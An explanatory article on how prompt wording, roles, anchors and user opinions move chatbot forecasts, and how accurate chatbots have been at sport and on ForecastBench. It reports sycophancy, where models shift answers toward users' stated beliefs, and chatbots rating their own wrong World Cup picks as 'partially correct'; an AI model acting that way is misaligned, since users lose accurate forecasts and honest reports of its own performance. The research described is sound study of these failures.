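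Pham and Cunningham (2024), in *Can Base ChatGPT be Used for Forecasting without Additional Optimization?*, compared asking ChatGPT for a prediction with asking it for a story. In the spring of 2023 they tested it on the 2022 Academy Awards, held six months after its training data ended. For the direct prompt, they listed the nominees and asked which was most likely to win. For the story prompt, they listed the same nominees and asked for a scene in which a family watches the ceremony on television and the presenter announces the winner. Two research assistants each entered every prompt 50 times, for 100 answers per prompt. With the GPT-4 version of ChatGPT, the story prompt produced a higher share of answers naming the real winner in every category.

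| Award and winner | Direct question | Story |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting actor, Troy Kotsur | 25% | 100% |
| Actor, Will Smith | 19% | 97% |
| Supporting actress, Ariana DeBose | 35% | 99% |
| Actress, Jessica Chastain | 13% | 42% |
| Picture, *CODA* | 2% | 18% |

Part of the gain came from getting ChatGPT to name one person. When asked directly about the best actor, it refused to choose almost half the time and named several people in another 26% of its answers. It gave a single name only 26 times, and 19 of those answers (73%) correctly named Smith. The story prompt therefore improved ChatGPT's choice of actor much less than the jump from 19% to 97% suggests.

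Refusals alone can't explain the difference between the prompts. For best actress, ChatGPT declined to choose in 40 of the 100 direct answers. Chastain's 13 mentions were about 22% of the rest, close to the 20% expected from random guessing among five nominees, whereas her share with the story prompt was 42%. Pham and Cunningham suspected that OpenAI had discouraged its chatbot from making predictions and that fiction got round this. They also considered that storytelling itself might help the model use what it had learned, but their experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

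Asking for a story also made ChatGPT give definite answers when it was wrong. The older GPT-3.5 version named J. K. Simmons as best supporting actor in 83 of 100 stories and Olivia Colman as best actress in 69. A presenter in a scene has to read out a name, so the story presents whichever name the model favours as the definite winner.

The perfect score for Kotsur calls for further caution. The 100 stories are repeated answers about one award, so they count as only one successful forecast. Also, no one could reasonably have been certain of Kotsur in September 2021, before anyone had voted. To check that ChatGPT had no access to later news, Pham and Cunningham asked it for winning lottery numbers, basketball results and the highest-grossing films of early 2022, and it failed each time. Those failures make general access to later news unlikely, but they don't rule out a few stray pages about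 the Oscars in the training data.

### Giving the chatbot a role

The same researchers varied the speaker in their stories. One prompt asked for a scene in which an unnamed economist reads out monthly inflation and unemployment rates in a lecture to undergraduates. Another had Jerome Powell, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, give the figures. ChatGPT had refused to forecast these figures when asked directly.

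The economist's forecasts were poor. With GPT-4, their range included the actual inflation rate in only four of the months. Powell's figures were closer, but they matched a survey of American consumers' inflation expectations better than inflation itself. This is consistent with the model reproducing what people had written about the future, though the experiment doesn't establish that it was.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the role either. The Powell prompt set the speech in October 2022 and asked for figures up to August, while the economist's prompt gave no date for the lecture and asked for figures only up to June. The audience and subject of the speech also differed. Any of these differences could have affected the numbers.

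Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, ran a more careful test of giving the model a role. Their control prompt asked only for a probability between 0% and 100%. They made 37 variations, most of which added one or two instructions, and gave all 38 prompts to four models with the same 100 yes-or-no questions. The answers became known in December 2024, after every model's training data ended. One variation told the model to answer as a superforecaster, a person with an exceptional record of accurate predictions.

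Giving the model the role of a superforecaster changed its average Brier score by 0.001, a negligible amount. In a second study, a longer version of the role changed it by 0.002. Telling the model that the stakes were high, or offering it a tip, made no significant difference either.

Asking a model to act as a "sage crypto analyst" might still affect its forecast differently from asking it to act as a superforecaster. Superforecasters have a method but no typical opinion on any given question, whereas people who write about cryptocurrency for a living are often enthusiastic about it. A model that has learned to imitate their writing might copy the enthusiasm along with the vocabulary. Nobody has tested this on the Bitcoin.com prompt, although it would only require running the prompt without the role and comparing the forecasts.

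### Prices, returns and anchors

For most price stories, the writer gives the chatbot some figures, and the form of those figures can matter a great deal. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) showed OpenAI's GPT-4o charts of the past year for about 500 combinations of a stock and a month. Some charts showed the price as a line, and others showed the same history as bars for each period's return (the percentage gain or loss). The model then forecast the next month.

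GPT-4o's forecasts were above the stock's historical average with a return chart and below it with a price chart. The gap was 1.76 percentage points a month, larger than the stocks' average historical return of 1.38% a month. Asking for next month's price instead of next month's return made little difference. In an earlier experiment on people, the wording of the question did matter, and return charts made the participants more pessimistic, the opposite of their effect on GPT-4o.

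The researchers also gave the model ten years of monthly returns as plain numbers and asked for an expected return with an 80% interval, a range meant to contain the result 80% of the time. They removed the names of the stocks so the model couldn't recall what had happened to them. GPT-4o's forecasts were too optimistic, averaging 2.0% a month when the real returns averaged 1.12%. Its intervals were also too narrow and contained the result only 69% of the time. A range from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the past returns would have contained it 78% of the time.

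The actual return was above the top of the model's range 19% of the time and below the bottom 11% of the time, when each should have been about 10%. So although the model expected too high a return on average, it underestimated how often a stock would do extremely well. It was much more overoptimistic over a longer horizon. When asked for the average monthly return over the next ten years, it answered 4.11%, which compounds to about 62% a year.

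GPT-4o also extrapolated too much from recent results. In 1,283 contests originally run for human investors, Chen and colleagues gave it twelve weeks of returns for ten stocks and asked it to rank the stocks for the following week. The latest week's returns influenced its ranking more than ten times as strongly as the previous week's, compared with about three times for the human entrants. Stocks that had just risen tended to do slightly worse the next week, so its rankings were worse than if it had ignored the recent returns.

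GPT-4o extrapolated from recent returns even when rises had usually been followed by falls. The researchers tested it on artificial market histories, and it relied on the latest month almost as heavily in histories with that pattern as in those where rises tended to continue. Relabelling the stock returns as changes in company cash flow made little difference. Models from other companies, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave similar market forecasts.

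The same habit of extending recent trends probably doesn't explain the bitcoin forecasts. The prompt described a 12% fall, from $109,356 to $96,000, and a chatbot that simply extended it would have predicted a lower price. General optimism is a more likely explanation, as is the prompt's mention of the $109,356 peak.

The peak might have acted as an anchor, a number that pulls an estimate toward it even when it has no bearing on the answer. But a recent peak shows how high buyers have been willing to go and roughly how much the price moves, so some effect on the forecast would be reasonable. The current price is even more useful, because without it a chatbot may work from an old one, as may have happened with Daodu's Solana forecasts.

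One could test for anchoring by replacing bitcoin's peak with an unrelated number of about the same size, such as a reference number at the top of the prompt. If that number also raised the forecasts, the chatbot would be anchoring. If only the real peak raised them, the chatbot would be using the peak as information, perhaps badly.

Schoenegger's team tested a prompt that warned the model against anchoring. The warning moved the forecasts slightly closer to 50% but had almost no effect on their accuracy. The models may not have been anchoring on those questions, or the warning may not have stopped them.

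Adding relevant facts to a prompt can also make a forecast worse, so reporters can't assume that background will help. In one version of the Powell story, Pham and Cunningham added that Russia had invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and that America and Europe were leading an embargo on Russian oil and gas. A fuel embargo is normally a reason to expect higher prices, but the inflation figures in these stories were lower than without these facts, and further from the truth.

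### Asking the opposite question

If a chatbot gives Spain a 60% chance of winning, it should give 40% to the question "Will Spain fail to win?" If its two answers don't add up to 100%, at least one must be wrong, and anyone can see this before the match is played.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned this into a test. Their measure comes from betting. Suppose a chatbot gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same election. A trader who could sell a $1 bet on each party at those prices would collect $1.20 and pay out no more than $1, a certain profit of at least 20 cents. The larger the profit that someone could guarantee, the more inconsistent the forecasts. For an event given probability p and its opposite given probability q, the measure is

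−2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

The result is zero when p and q add up to 1. For answers of 50% and 60% it is about 0.01, which the researchers took as the threshold for failure. Answers of 89% and 1% also miss 100% by ten points, but they score about 0.057 because errors near certainty are more serious. In practice, the difference between a 1% and an 11% chance is larger than the difference between 50% and 60%.

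OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the better reasoning models at the time, failed this test on 58% of the pairs from forecasting websites and 52% of the pairs made from news articles. It failed about as often, 56% and 53% of the time, when Paleka and colleagues reworded a question without changing its meaning, so asking the opposite question may not have been the main problem. Some of the inconsistency could be ordinary variation between runs, because the model answered each question separately.

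The model did better on a test that suits price stories. If one event can't happen without another, it can't be more likely than the other. Bitcoin can't finish above $150,000 without also finishing above $100,000, so the probability of finishing above $150,000 should never be higher. On pairs of this kind, o1-mini failed 27% and 18% of the time. A reporter could run the same check with two extra questions and could spot an inconsistent forecast before the year ended.

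Passing a consistency test is weaker evidence about a chatbot's accuracy than failing one. A chatbot that answered 50% to everything would pass the test of opposites perfectly, but its forecasts would be useless. Among the models in the study, those that did better on opposites also had better Brier scores on the questions from forecasting websites, but not on those from news articles. Scores on tests involving conditional probabilities, such as the chance of one event if another happens, were much more closely related to accuracy. The researchers also built a system that adjusted a model's forecasts to make them agree with each other. This made the forecasts more consistent on the tests used for the adjustment, but not reliably more accurate.

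### How sycophancy arises

Sycophancy can also move a forecast, and it probably owes a good deal to training on people's ratings.

In a common version of this training, people compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers use the choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score. In the usual formula, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

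1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The developers then adjust the chatbot to produce higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. If the adjustment works perfectly, it multiplies the odds of A against B by e^(score difference/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty.

This can turn a mild human preference into a strong tendency in the chatbot. As an invented example, suppose raters choose the answer that agrees with them 60% of the time when two answers are otherwise equally good. The score difference is then log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the chatbot originally gave each answer half the time and β is 0.2, training multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by about 7.6, so the chatbot gives it 88% of the time. Real training never works this neatly.

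A person who rates a chatbot's forecast of next month's match doesn't know the result, so the rating can reward only how good the forecast looks. Developers can avoid this problem by training the chatbot on questions whose outcomes are already known and scoring its answers against those outcomes.

Ratings may not fully explain sycophancy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports that Wang and colleagues (2025) traced sycophancy to the later layers of language models by examining activity inside the models. These layers are the last stages of calculation before a model produces a word, and there the user's opinion overrode facts the models had learned. This finding concerns where sycophancy happens inside a model, so approval training could still be the cause.

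### How researchers measure it

The simplest way to test the effect of wording is to ask a question with a known answer, then ask it again with a mistaken opinion attached, such as "I believe the answer is X". Wang and colleagues found that models agreed with the mistake 63.7% of the time on average across seven model families, with rates ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. These figures are from 2025 or earlier and may not hold for chatbots in December 2026.

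The way a user states an opinion can also change a chatbot's answer. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which "I'm sure" and "I think" led to different answers. It also describes work by Fanous and colleagues (2025), who objected to models' answers and found that objections citing a source changed the most answers. A reporter who replies to a forecast with "but the analysts at this bank say $150,000" is using a similar technique, probably without meaning to.

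Both methods have a weakness when applied to forecasts, because nobody knows the right answer in advance and a chatbot isn't necessarily wrong to change its answer. A user's opinion can be evidence. If a team's physiotherapist tells a chatbot that the team will lose, the chatbot should lower its estimate of the team's chances.

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, tried to separate reasonable changes in models' probability estimates from sycophantic ones. They asked models for a probability three times: with no opinion in the prompt, with an unnamed person's opinion, and with the same opinion presented as the user's own. Attributing the opinion to the user instead of an unnamed person adds no information about the world, so any extra change in the estimate is a sign of sycophancy.

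They also compared each answer with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a probability in response to evidence. If X is the event and E is the evidence, then

P(X given E) = P(E given X) × P(X) / [P(E given X) × P(X) + P(E given not X) × P(not X)]

The researchers asked the model for every probability on the right-hand side, calculated the answer those probabilities implied, and compared it with the probability the model gave. The comparison shows whether a forecast follows from the model's other estimates, but not whether it is correct.

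A made-up case shows how the two tests fit together. A chatbot gives Norway a 30% chance of beating Brazil. A user then writes, "I think Norway will win." Suppose the chatbot estimates that a user would say this in 50% of cases where Norway goes on to win and in 40% of cases where it doesn't. Bayes' rule then gives

0.5 × 0.3 / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7) ≈ 0.35

so a rise from 30% to 35% is legitimate. If the chatbot says 38% when the opinion comes from somebody else, it has overreacted by three points, but not out of deference to the user. If it says 50% when the opinion is the user's own, the additional 12 points are sycophancy.

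In one of the experiment's three tasks, the model read part of a conversation, such as a negotiation, and forecast how it would end. In the other two, it judged what is moral and what different cultures find acceptable. Atwell and colleagues report clear evidence of sycophantic shifts across several models and all three tasks. Sycophancy usually made a model's errors worse if it already reacted too strongly to evidence, but could accidentally bring it nearer to the right answer if it reacted too weakly.

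They also reduced both sycophancy and the errors in updating by giving models further training that rewarded them for following Bayes' rule. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) warns against judging a treatment only by how much it reduces sycophancy, because a chatbot can be made less sycophantic by making it ignore its users, even when they correct it. The October paper describes sycophancy about facts as updating further towards the user's belief than its value as evidence justifies. It adds that the weight a claim of expertise deserves depends on what the chatbot is for and what is at stake.

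### When the user hopes for a result

The users in the BASIL experiment stated a prediction, but many people who ask chatbots about football or cryptocurrency have a hope instead. A hope would make a cleaner test because "I hope Norway wins" contains almost no information about the match and should barely change the forecast, whereas "I think Norway will win" might reflect some knowledge of the team.

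To run the test, someone would ask a chatbot many times, in separate conversations, for the probability that Norway wins. They would say they hope Norway wins in half of the conversations and that they hope Brazil wins in the other half. The difference between the two average forecasts would be the effect of the stated hope. If the averages were 40% and 30%, the probability in a headline could differ by ten percentage points depending on which team's supporter asked. A similar test for prices could have the user claim to own bitcoin in one version and to be betting against it in the other.

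BASIL found such an effect for predictions, which makes one plausible for hopes, but it doesn't give a size for hopes. None of the four elements of the Bitcoin.com prompt is a hope. A chatbot might guess that someone who asks for a crypto analyst would like good news, but that is a much weaker signal than the ones researchers have tested.

Anchoring, sycophancy and legitimate updating can all produce the same number, so a single answer can't tell them apart.

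| What moves the forecast | Name | Change to the bitcoin prompt that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Information that bears on the price | Legitimate updating | Add or remove a relevant fact |
| A number, even an irrelevant one | Anchoring | Replace the peak with a number unrelated to bitcoin |
| What the user believes or wants | Sycophancy | Reverse the user's stated opinion or hope |

### Many changes do little

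The evidence does not show that reporters can use prompt wording to get any forecast they like from a chatbot, or to make it forecast well. In the main analysis by Schoenegger and colleagues, none of the 37 altered prompts improved accuracy significantly. The best one asked in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur. It lowered the Brier score by 0.014, from a little over 0.2, a change too small to distinguish from chance after the researchers allowed for the number of prompts they had tried. A simpler analysis did find small benefits from that prompt and from one that told the model to begin with the base rate, which is how often such events happen in general.

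Two prompts made the forecasts significantly worse, each raising the Brier score by about 0.03. One made the models propose several forecasts, evaluate them and select one. The other told the models to use Bayesian reasoning, so asking a model to update well may not fix bad updating. The BASIL researchers trained their models, which is a much stronger intervention than an instruction.

Elaborate prompts did not significantly improve the forecasts either. In the second study, the researchers combined the most promising instructions, used prompts written by OpenAI's and Anthropic's automatic tools, and added two reasoning models. A detailed procedure written by experienced human forecasters made the results worse.

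Chen and colleagues also found that changing the prompt didn't stop GPT-4o from extrapolating from recent returns in its stock forecasts. Telling it to avoid human biases had little effect. The most successful prompt summarised research on how investors extrapolate from recent returns and warned that such expectations are often wrong. It reduced the weight GPT-4o gave to the latest month's return by about a third.

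These results are about accuracy, but a prompt can change a forecast without changing its accuracy. If an event has a true chance of 50%, forecasts of 45% and 55% have the same expected Brier score, although the first reads as "probably not" and the second as "probably". In the second study, the average forecast on the same 100 questions was about 38% with one prompt and 50% with another. The first prompt was about as accurate as the control, while the second, which was the human forecasters' procedure, was less accurate.

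Yes-or-no questions also limit how far an answer can move, because a probability has to stay between 0% and 100%. A bitcoin price has no upper limit. The prompts in price stories often ask for this kind of open-ended number, which nobody in these accuracy tests had to give.

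## How accurate the forecasts are

Sport provides the best public record of chatbots' forecasts, because results arrive within days and some outlets keep count. During the 2025 season of the NFL, the American professional football league, USA Today had Copilot pick the winner of every game. After eleven weeks, Copilot had 109 correct picks, 54 wrong ones and a tie, according to *NFL Week 12 predictions by Microsoft Copilot AI for every game* (2025). In mid-December, Whitt reported 138 correct picks, 70 wrong ones and a tie, which covers 209 of the 272 regular-season games.

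### Picking winners

Copilot's 66% success rate is about what a person would have achieved by picking the betting favourite in every match. Greenberg and Solak (2026), in *2025 NFL betting wrapped*, report that favourites won 65.9% of that season's matches. At that rate, picking favourites would have given 137 correct picks over the 208 matches in Copilot's record that had a winner, one fewer than Copilot's 138. The comparison is slightly uneven because the favourites' rate covers the whole season.

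The rate at which favourites win also changes from year to year. It was 71.7% in 2024, by Greenberg and Solak's count, while Fortune (2025) put the average for 2020 to 2023 at 66.2%. A chatbot that picked 66% of winners in 2024 would have done much worse than someone who always picked the favourite.

Human experts did no better than Copilot in 2025. Bhanpuri, Blair and colleagues (2026), five editors at the league's website, each predicted every match and were right 63.1% to 65.3% of the time. In *The Final Whistle*, Meyer describes entering three chatbots in a season-long football pool and competing against them. Each week the chatbots got the same prompt, which included injury reports, team records and betting lines.

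| Forecaster, 2025 season | Winners picked |
|---|---|
| Copilot, to mid-December | 66.3% |
| Betting favourites | 65.9% |
| Best of the five editors | 65.3% |
| Meyer | 65.3% |
| Claude, in Meyer's pool | 63.8% |
| Perplexity, in Meyer's pool | 63.1% |
| ChatGPT, in Meyer's pool | 58.7% |

Most of these gaps are too small to mean much. Over 208 matches, a 66% success rate has a standard error of √(0.66 × 0.34 / 208), or about 3.3 percentage points. ChatGPT's result is harder to attribute to chance, since it made about 20 fewer correct picks than it would have at the favourites' success rate. Meyer's prompt told the chatbots to take some risks instead of just following the odds, which makes sense for winning a 30-person pool but usually means fewer correct picks. But Claude and Perplexity had the same instruction and did better.

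Shorter records are even weaker evidence of skill. Fox News' *Human vs. ChatGPT NFL Week 2 betting picks* (2026) called ChatGPT's first week "disastrous" because it lost all five bets. If each bet has an even chance of winning, a forecaster with no skill will lose all five about once in 32 weeks.

Measuring a chatbot's accuracy also requires a rule about which predictions count. Before the NFL playoffs, Copilot predicted that Seattle would win the Super Bowl. USA Today reported that it switched to Denver a week later. By the eve of the Super Bowl, after Denver had been eliminated, it was backing Seattle again, according to a later USA Today story. Seattle won, so an outlet could truthfully report that Copilot had picked either the right champion or the wrong one.

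### What a list of winners leaves out

Forecasts from Cortana, Microsoft's earlier forecaster, included more information than Copilot's weekly picks do. Business Insider's *The computer model that nailed the NFL's regular season* tracked Cortana through the 2017 season, except for the final week. Cortana picked the winner in 162 of 240 games, or 68%. The Elo system run by the website FiveThirtyEight, which rates teams from their past results, picked 154. Cortana's accuracy rose from 56% in the early weeks to 75% over the last ten.

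Both systems attached a probability to each pick. Before a playoff game between New England and Tennessee, both picked New England, but Elo gave it an 85% chance and Cortana 74%. A list of predicted winners would hide that difference, but the Brier score, where lower is better, reflects it. Elo scores 0.02 and Cortana 0.07 if New England wins, and they score 0.72 and 0.55 if it loses.

Two forecasters who make identical picks over a season can have very different Brier scores. Suppose both get 66% of their picks right, but one gives every pick a probability of 66% and the other gives every pick 95%. The first has an average Brier score of about 0.22. The second has about 0.31, which is worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. If a newspaper printed only their predicted winners, they would have the same record, and readers couldn't tell which one was well calibrated.

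Predicted scores might give a little information about how confident Copilot was. It had Denver winning one playoff match by seven points and the next by four, which could mean it was more confident about the first. Someone could test this by sorting a season of Copilot's picks by predicted margin and checking whether the wide-margin picks won more often. Without that test, Copilot may have predicted 23–19 for the second match simply because it looks like a typical football score.

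### Four chatbots at the World Cup

*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) reports the fullest test of ordinary chatbots. The researchers asked the consumer versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, with web search, about all 104 matches. They sent each chatbot the same prompt about 24 hours before kick-off and kept every answer. The prompt asked for the probabilities of a win for either team and of a draw, a virtual bet of up to $100, the reasoning and the main web sources. Because the chatbots answered before each match, they could not have learned its result in training.

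The researchers scored bookmakers' odds as a fifth forecaster. The probabilities implied by the odds added up to about 105% on average, because bookmakers build in a profit, so the researchers removed the excess. All forecasts were for the result after 90 minutes, so a knockout match that went to extra time counted as a draw.

With three possible results, the Brier score adds up three squared gaps:

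(p₁ − y₁)² + (p₂ − y₂)² + (p₃ − y₃)²

where y is again 1 for the result that happened and 0 for the others. One chatbot gave Brazil a 55% chance of beating Norway, with 25% for a draw and 20% for Norway. Norway won 2–1, so the forecast scored 0.55² + 0.25² + 0.80², or about 1.0. An answer of one third for each result always scores 0.667, which means that these figures aren't comparable with scores on yes-or-no questions.

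| Forecaster | Top pick correct | Brier score | Average chance of a draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 66% | 0.4705 | 23.4% |
| ChatGPT | 68% | 0.4729 | 23.5% |
| Gemini | 65% | 0.4828 | 23.8% |
| Grok | 68% | 0.4706 | 22.7% |
| Bookmakers' odds | 68% | 0.4688 | 22.9% |

No chatbot had a better Brier score than the odds over the whole tournament, but the margin was tiny. Under log loss, another standard score that penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, Grok and Claude did very slightly better than the odds. According to the paper, the odds also had the best Brier score within each phase, but its own figures show Gemini marginally ahead in the group stage and the other three chatbots ahead in the knockout rounds. It seems fairer to say that the chatbots roughly matched the odds, with Gemini a little behind overall.

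Matching bookmakers' odds is an achievement, since they are hard to beat. But the researchers mostly used one bookmaker's opening odds, and the chatbots answered a day before kick-off, when more recent news and prices were available. Closing odds averaged over many bookmakers would probably have been harder to match.

The chatbots' probabilities also followed the odds closely. Across the 104 matches, the correlation between a chatbot's probability for the first-named team and the probability implied by the odds was between 0.97 and 0.99, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Ding and colleagues conclude that the chatbots were, roughly speaking, restating the odds. That fits Claude, which cited the market in every forecast, and ChatGPT, which cited it in 92% of them. Gemini cited it in only 12% and mostly discussed attack, defence and form, yet its probabilities were still close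 to those implied by the odds. The correlation can't show whether Gemini used the odds without mentioning them or reached similar probabilities from the football information.

### Too little confidence, and some bad bets

All four chatbots were underconfident, meaning the teams they favoured won more often than their stated probabilities implied. The average gap ranged from about 7 percentage points for Gemini to 12 for Claude. Claude's picks won 66% of the time, which implies that it gave them an average probability of roughly 55%. Over 104 matches, luck alone would typically move that success rate by about 5 points, so it could fairly easily explain Gemini's gap but less easily Claude's.

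Favourites also won more often in this tournament than the odds implied. Teams with about a 48% chance according to the odds won 62% of the time, and those with about 62% won 78% of the time. The odds were therefore underconfident too, as a chatbot that followed them would have been. The same chatbots could look overconfident at a World Cup with more upsets.

The chatbots differed far more in their returns on virtual bets than in the quality of their forecasts. Grok made a return of 10.3% on the money it staked and ChatGPT 8.0%, while Claude lost 18.1%. Claude bet against the market's favourite in 58% of its bets, often on draws and outsiders to which it gave a higher probability than the market did. Betting a flat $100 on the favourite in every match would have returned about 10%. Claude's probabilities were about as good as Grok's, but it used them badly, so betting features such as the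 one at Fox News test something different from forecasting. The paper's abstract states that betting against the market was unprofitable for all four chatbots, which isn't quite right, since Grok made a profit on its five such bets, although five is too few to show whether the approach works.

After each match, the researchers told the chatbots the score and asked them to assess their own forecasts. Gemini labelled 86% of its wrong picks "incorrect". ChatGPT labelled 36% of its wrong picks "incorrect" and another 55% "partially correct". A reporter who asks a chatbot how last week's predictions went could get a flattering answer, so the reporter should check the predictions against the results.

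### Why a good forecaster may never predict a draw

The chatbots gave draws an average chance of about 23%, which works out to roughly 24 draws in 104 matches. Yet a list of the result they rated most likely in each match might not include any draws, and Footy Stat Machine's predicted scores included none. A draw can be the most likely result only if its chance is above one third, which is uncommon in football.

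Asking for a score instead of a result can change this. Suppose two equal teams each average 1.3 goals, and their goals follow the Poisson distribution, a standard model for counting events that happen at a steady average rate. The most likely score is 1–1, at about 12.5%, ahead of 1–0 and 0–1 at 9.7% each. Yet a draw of any kind has only a 26% chance, against 37% for each team to win. The same forecaster could honestly answer "1–1" when asked for the score and name a winner when asked for the result. This may be why Copilot's weekly scores for the BBC included some draws.

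### When four chatbots agree

Agreement among chatbots is weaker evidence than it looks, because they can make the same mistakes. The four in the World Cup study had the same top pick in 96 of the 104 matches (92%). None of them got more than 71 matches right, so they must have been wrong together at least 25 times. (The paper describes eight shared misses, apparently counting only the knockout rounds.) If four forecasters each missed a third of matches independently, they would all miss the same one about once in 81 matches.

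Some of that overlap is innocent. Any four sensible forecasters will back most of the favourites and go wrong together when a favourite loses. The more important question is how far their errors in judging the chances are related. If n forecasters are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, averaging them reduces the random error only as much as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

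independent forecasters would. With four chatbots and a correlation of 0.9, which is an invented figure, the answer is 4/3.7, or about 1.1. Asking three more chatbots would then add almost nothing to asking one.

Chatbots can agree because they have read the same odds, but they can also agree without seeing any. Hari (2026), in *NFL Predictions Week 3*, asked six AI models to estimate the chances in NFL matches without showing them the odds. All six gave Denver a 60% to 63% chance of beating the Los Angeles Rams, while the price on the prediction market Kalshi implied 44.5%. Over the first two weeks of the season, the market had been closer to the result than the models in 22 of 32 matches. If the market and the models were equally accurate, the market would do that well about one time in 40. A reader who saw only the six answers might have taken them for six separate reasons to back Denver.

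Copilot, Gemini and Meta AI all picked Seattle to win the Super Bowl, as did USA Today's six human experts. Before the game, the paper suggested that the picks matched because chatbots draw on content written by people.

### ForecastBench and the superforecasters

A much stronger claim about AI forecasting came in July 2026 from ForecastBench, a continuing test of yes-or-no forecasts run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Half the questions in each round are "dataset questions", which its software generates from records such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half are "market questions", taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. One market question was whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup.

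The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. Its p-value for overall accuracy was 0.41, meaning that if Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction 41% of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. A test with few questions can easily miss a real difference, so a high p-value doesn't prove that two forecasters are equally accurate. The institute claimed only that parity was "likely" and described the results as more consistent with parity than with a win for AI.

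These systems do much more than answer a single typed prompt, such as the six-word one the BBC gave Copilot. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, writes search queries, fetches recent material and filters it for relevance and date. Several models then make forecasts, and another model examines their reasoning and produces the final probability. Torchcast, which led an early ranking on dataset questions, combines commercial models with models it trained for forecasting.

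Purpose-built systems can do well at football too. Logic's *Three Years Of Predicting Football with LLMs* describes a bot that finished in the top 5.9% of entrants in ESPN's contest for picking NFL winners, though it picked the wrong team to win the Super Bowl. It finished in the top 1.5% at picking against the spread, which means predicting whether a team will beat the bookmakers' expected margin.

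### The argument over the human baseline

The loudest objections came from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts and so has an interest in the answer. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human scores come from a single exercise in July 2024. The superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although earlier research found that teams do better. The AI systems have since improved and have answered different questions, so ForecastBench has to adjust for difficulty to compare their scores with the humans'. The institute agrees that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

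An earlier piece, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, argued in April that dataset questions suit AI systems because they reward looking up records and calculating base rates. It also objected that developers now know where those questions come from. At the time, the superforecasters scored 80.3 on market questions, compared with 75.8 for the best AI system. These scores are on the Brier Index, a rescaled Brier score on which perfect forecasts earn 100 and answering 50% every time earns 50.

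By August Cassi was ahead of the superforecasters on ForecastBench's index, 76.6 to 75.6, but the superforecasters' forecasts hadn't changed. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) traced the fall in their score to the way ForecastBench adjusts the index as the pool of questions gets harder, so scores from April and August aren't directly comparable. It also found that the superforecasters' market score was based on just 57 questions with known answers.

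### Are the systems only copying prices?

Good Judgment's other objection matters more for chatbot stories. ForecastBench included a recent market price in the prompt for each market question, and some models repeated it. The predictions of GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. A model can get a respectable score by copying the prices instead of making its own forecasts.

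But the superforecasters also had the prices, and some mentioned them when explaining their forecasts. A fairer test is whether a forecaster can improve on the price. Dominus checked 527 entries and found that 442 did significantly worse than the market price on the day the forecasts were due. After correcting for the number of tests, Dominus found that none did significantly better. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest, and each beat the price when tested alone. Dominus considers testing them alone reasonable because other people had singled out both beforehand.

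The due-date price is a hard standard to meet because the price in the prompt was ten days older. But a forecaster that just repeated the older price would have scored about 70.9 on the Brier Index, and 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries did no better.

The institute also ran plain models, without the extra tools that companies add. Their median score was 51.5 when the prompt didn't include the price, barely better than answering 50% to everything. Including the price raised the median to 68.1, which is still lower than the models would have scored by copying the price. Of the results in ForecastBench, those runs are the most similar to a reporter asking a chatbot a single question. But they include older models, and a current chatbot with web search should score higher than 51.5, partly because it can look up a price.

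The Financial Times ran a related test on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. According to Good Judgment, an AI system matched the market but didn't beat it, and its stated reasoning relied heavily on market prices. The newspaper tested the system on past decisions, a method that has its own problems. Good Judgment adds that its superforecasters gave the September 2025 rate cut a 100% chance, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI system had dipped below 90%. The superforecasters were right, but this is weak evidence that they are more skilled. When an event happens, a forecast of 100% improves the Brier score by only 0.006 over a forecast of 92%, and a forecaster who often claims certainty will eventually be wrong and receive a large penalty.

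### When ChatGPT shows the market's odds

In July 2026, ChatGPT began showing market prices in its answers about World Cup matches. Miranda (2026) reported in *ChatGPT ya puede predecir quién ganará el Mundial*, an article for the Spanish-language site Hipertextual, that OpenAI had made a deal with Kalshi. When a user asked about a particular match, ChatGPT displayed a chart of each team's chances, taken directly from Kalshi's market. The feature covered only the World Cup, and users couldn't place bets through it. For other sports, ChatGPT used information from betting websites.

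According to Miranda's headline, ChatGPT can now predict the World Cup winner, and Spain isn't the favourite. The figures are actually Kalshi's, as the article explains. Kalshi's odds favoured France over Spain in the semi-final, but Spain won. OpenAI's model hadn't calculated the odds, so this wasn't its mistake, and one upset doesn't show that Kalshi's odds were bad.

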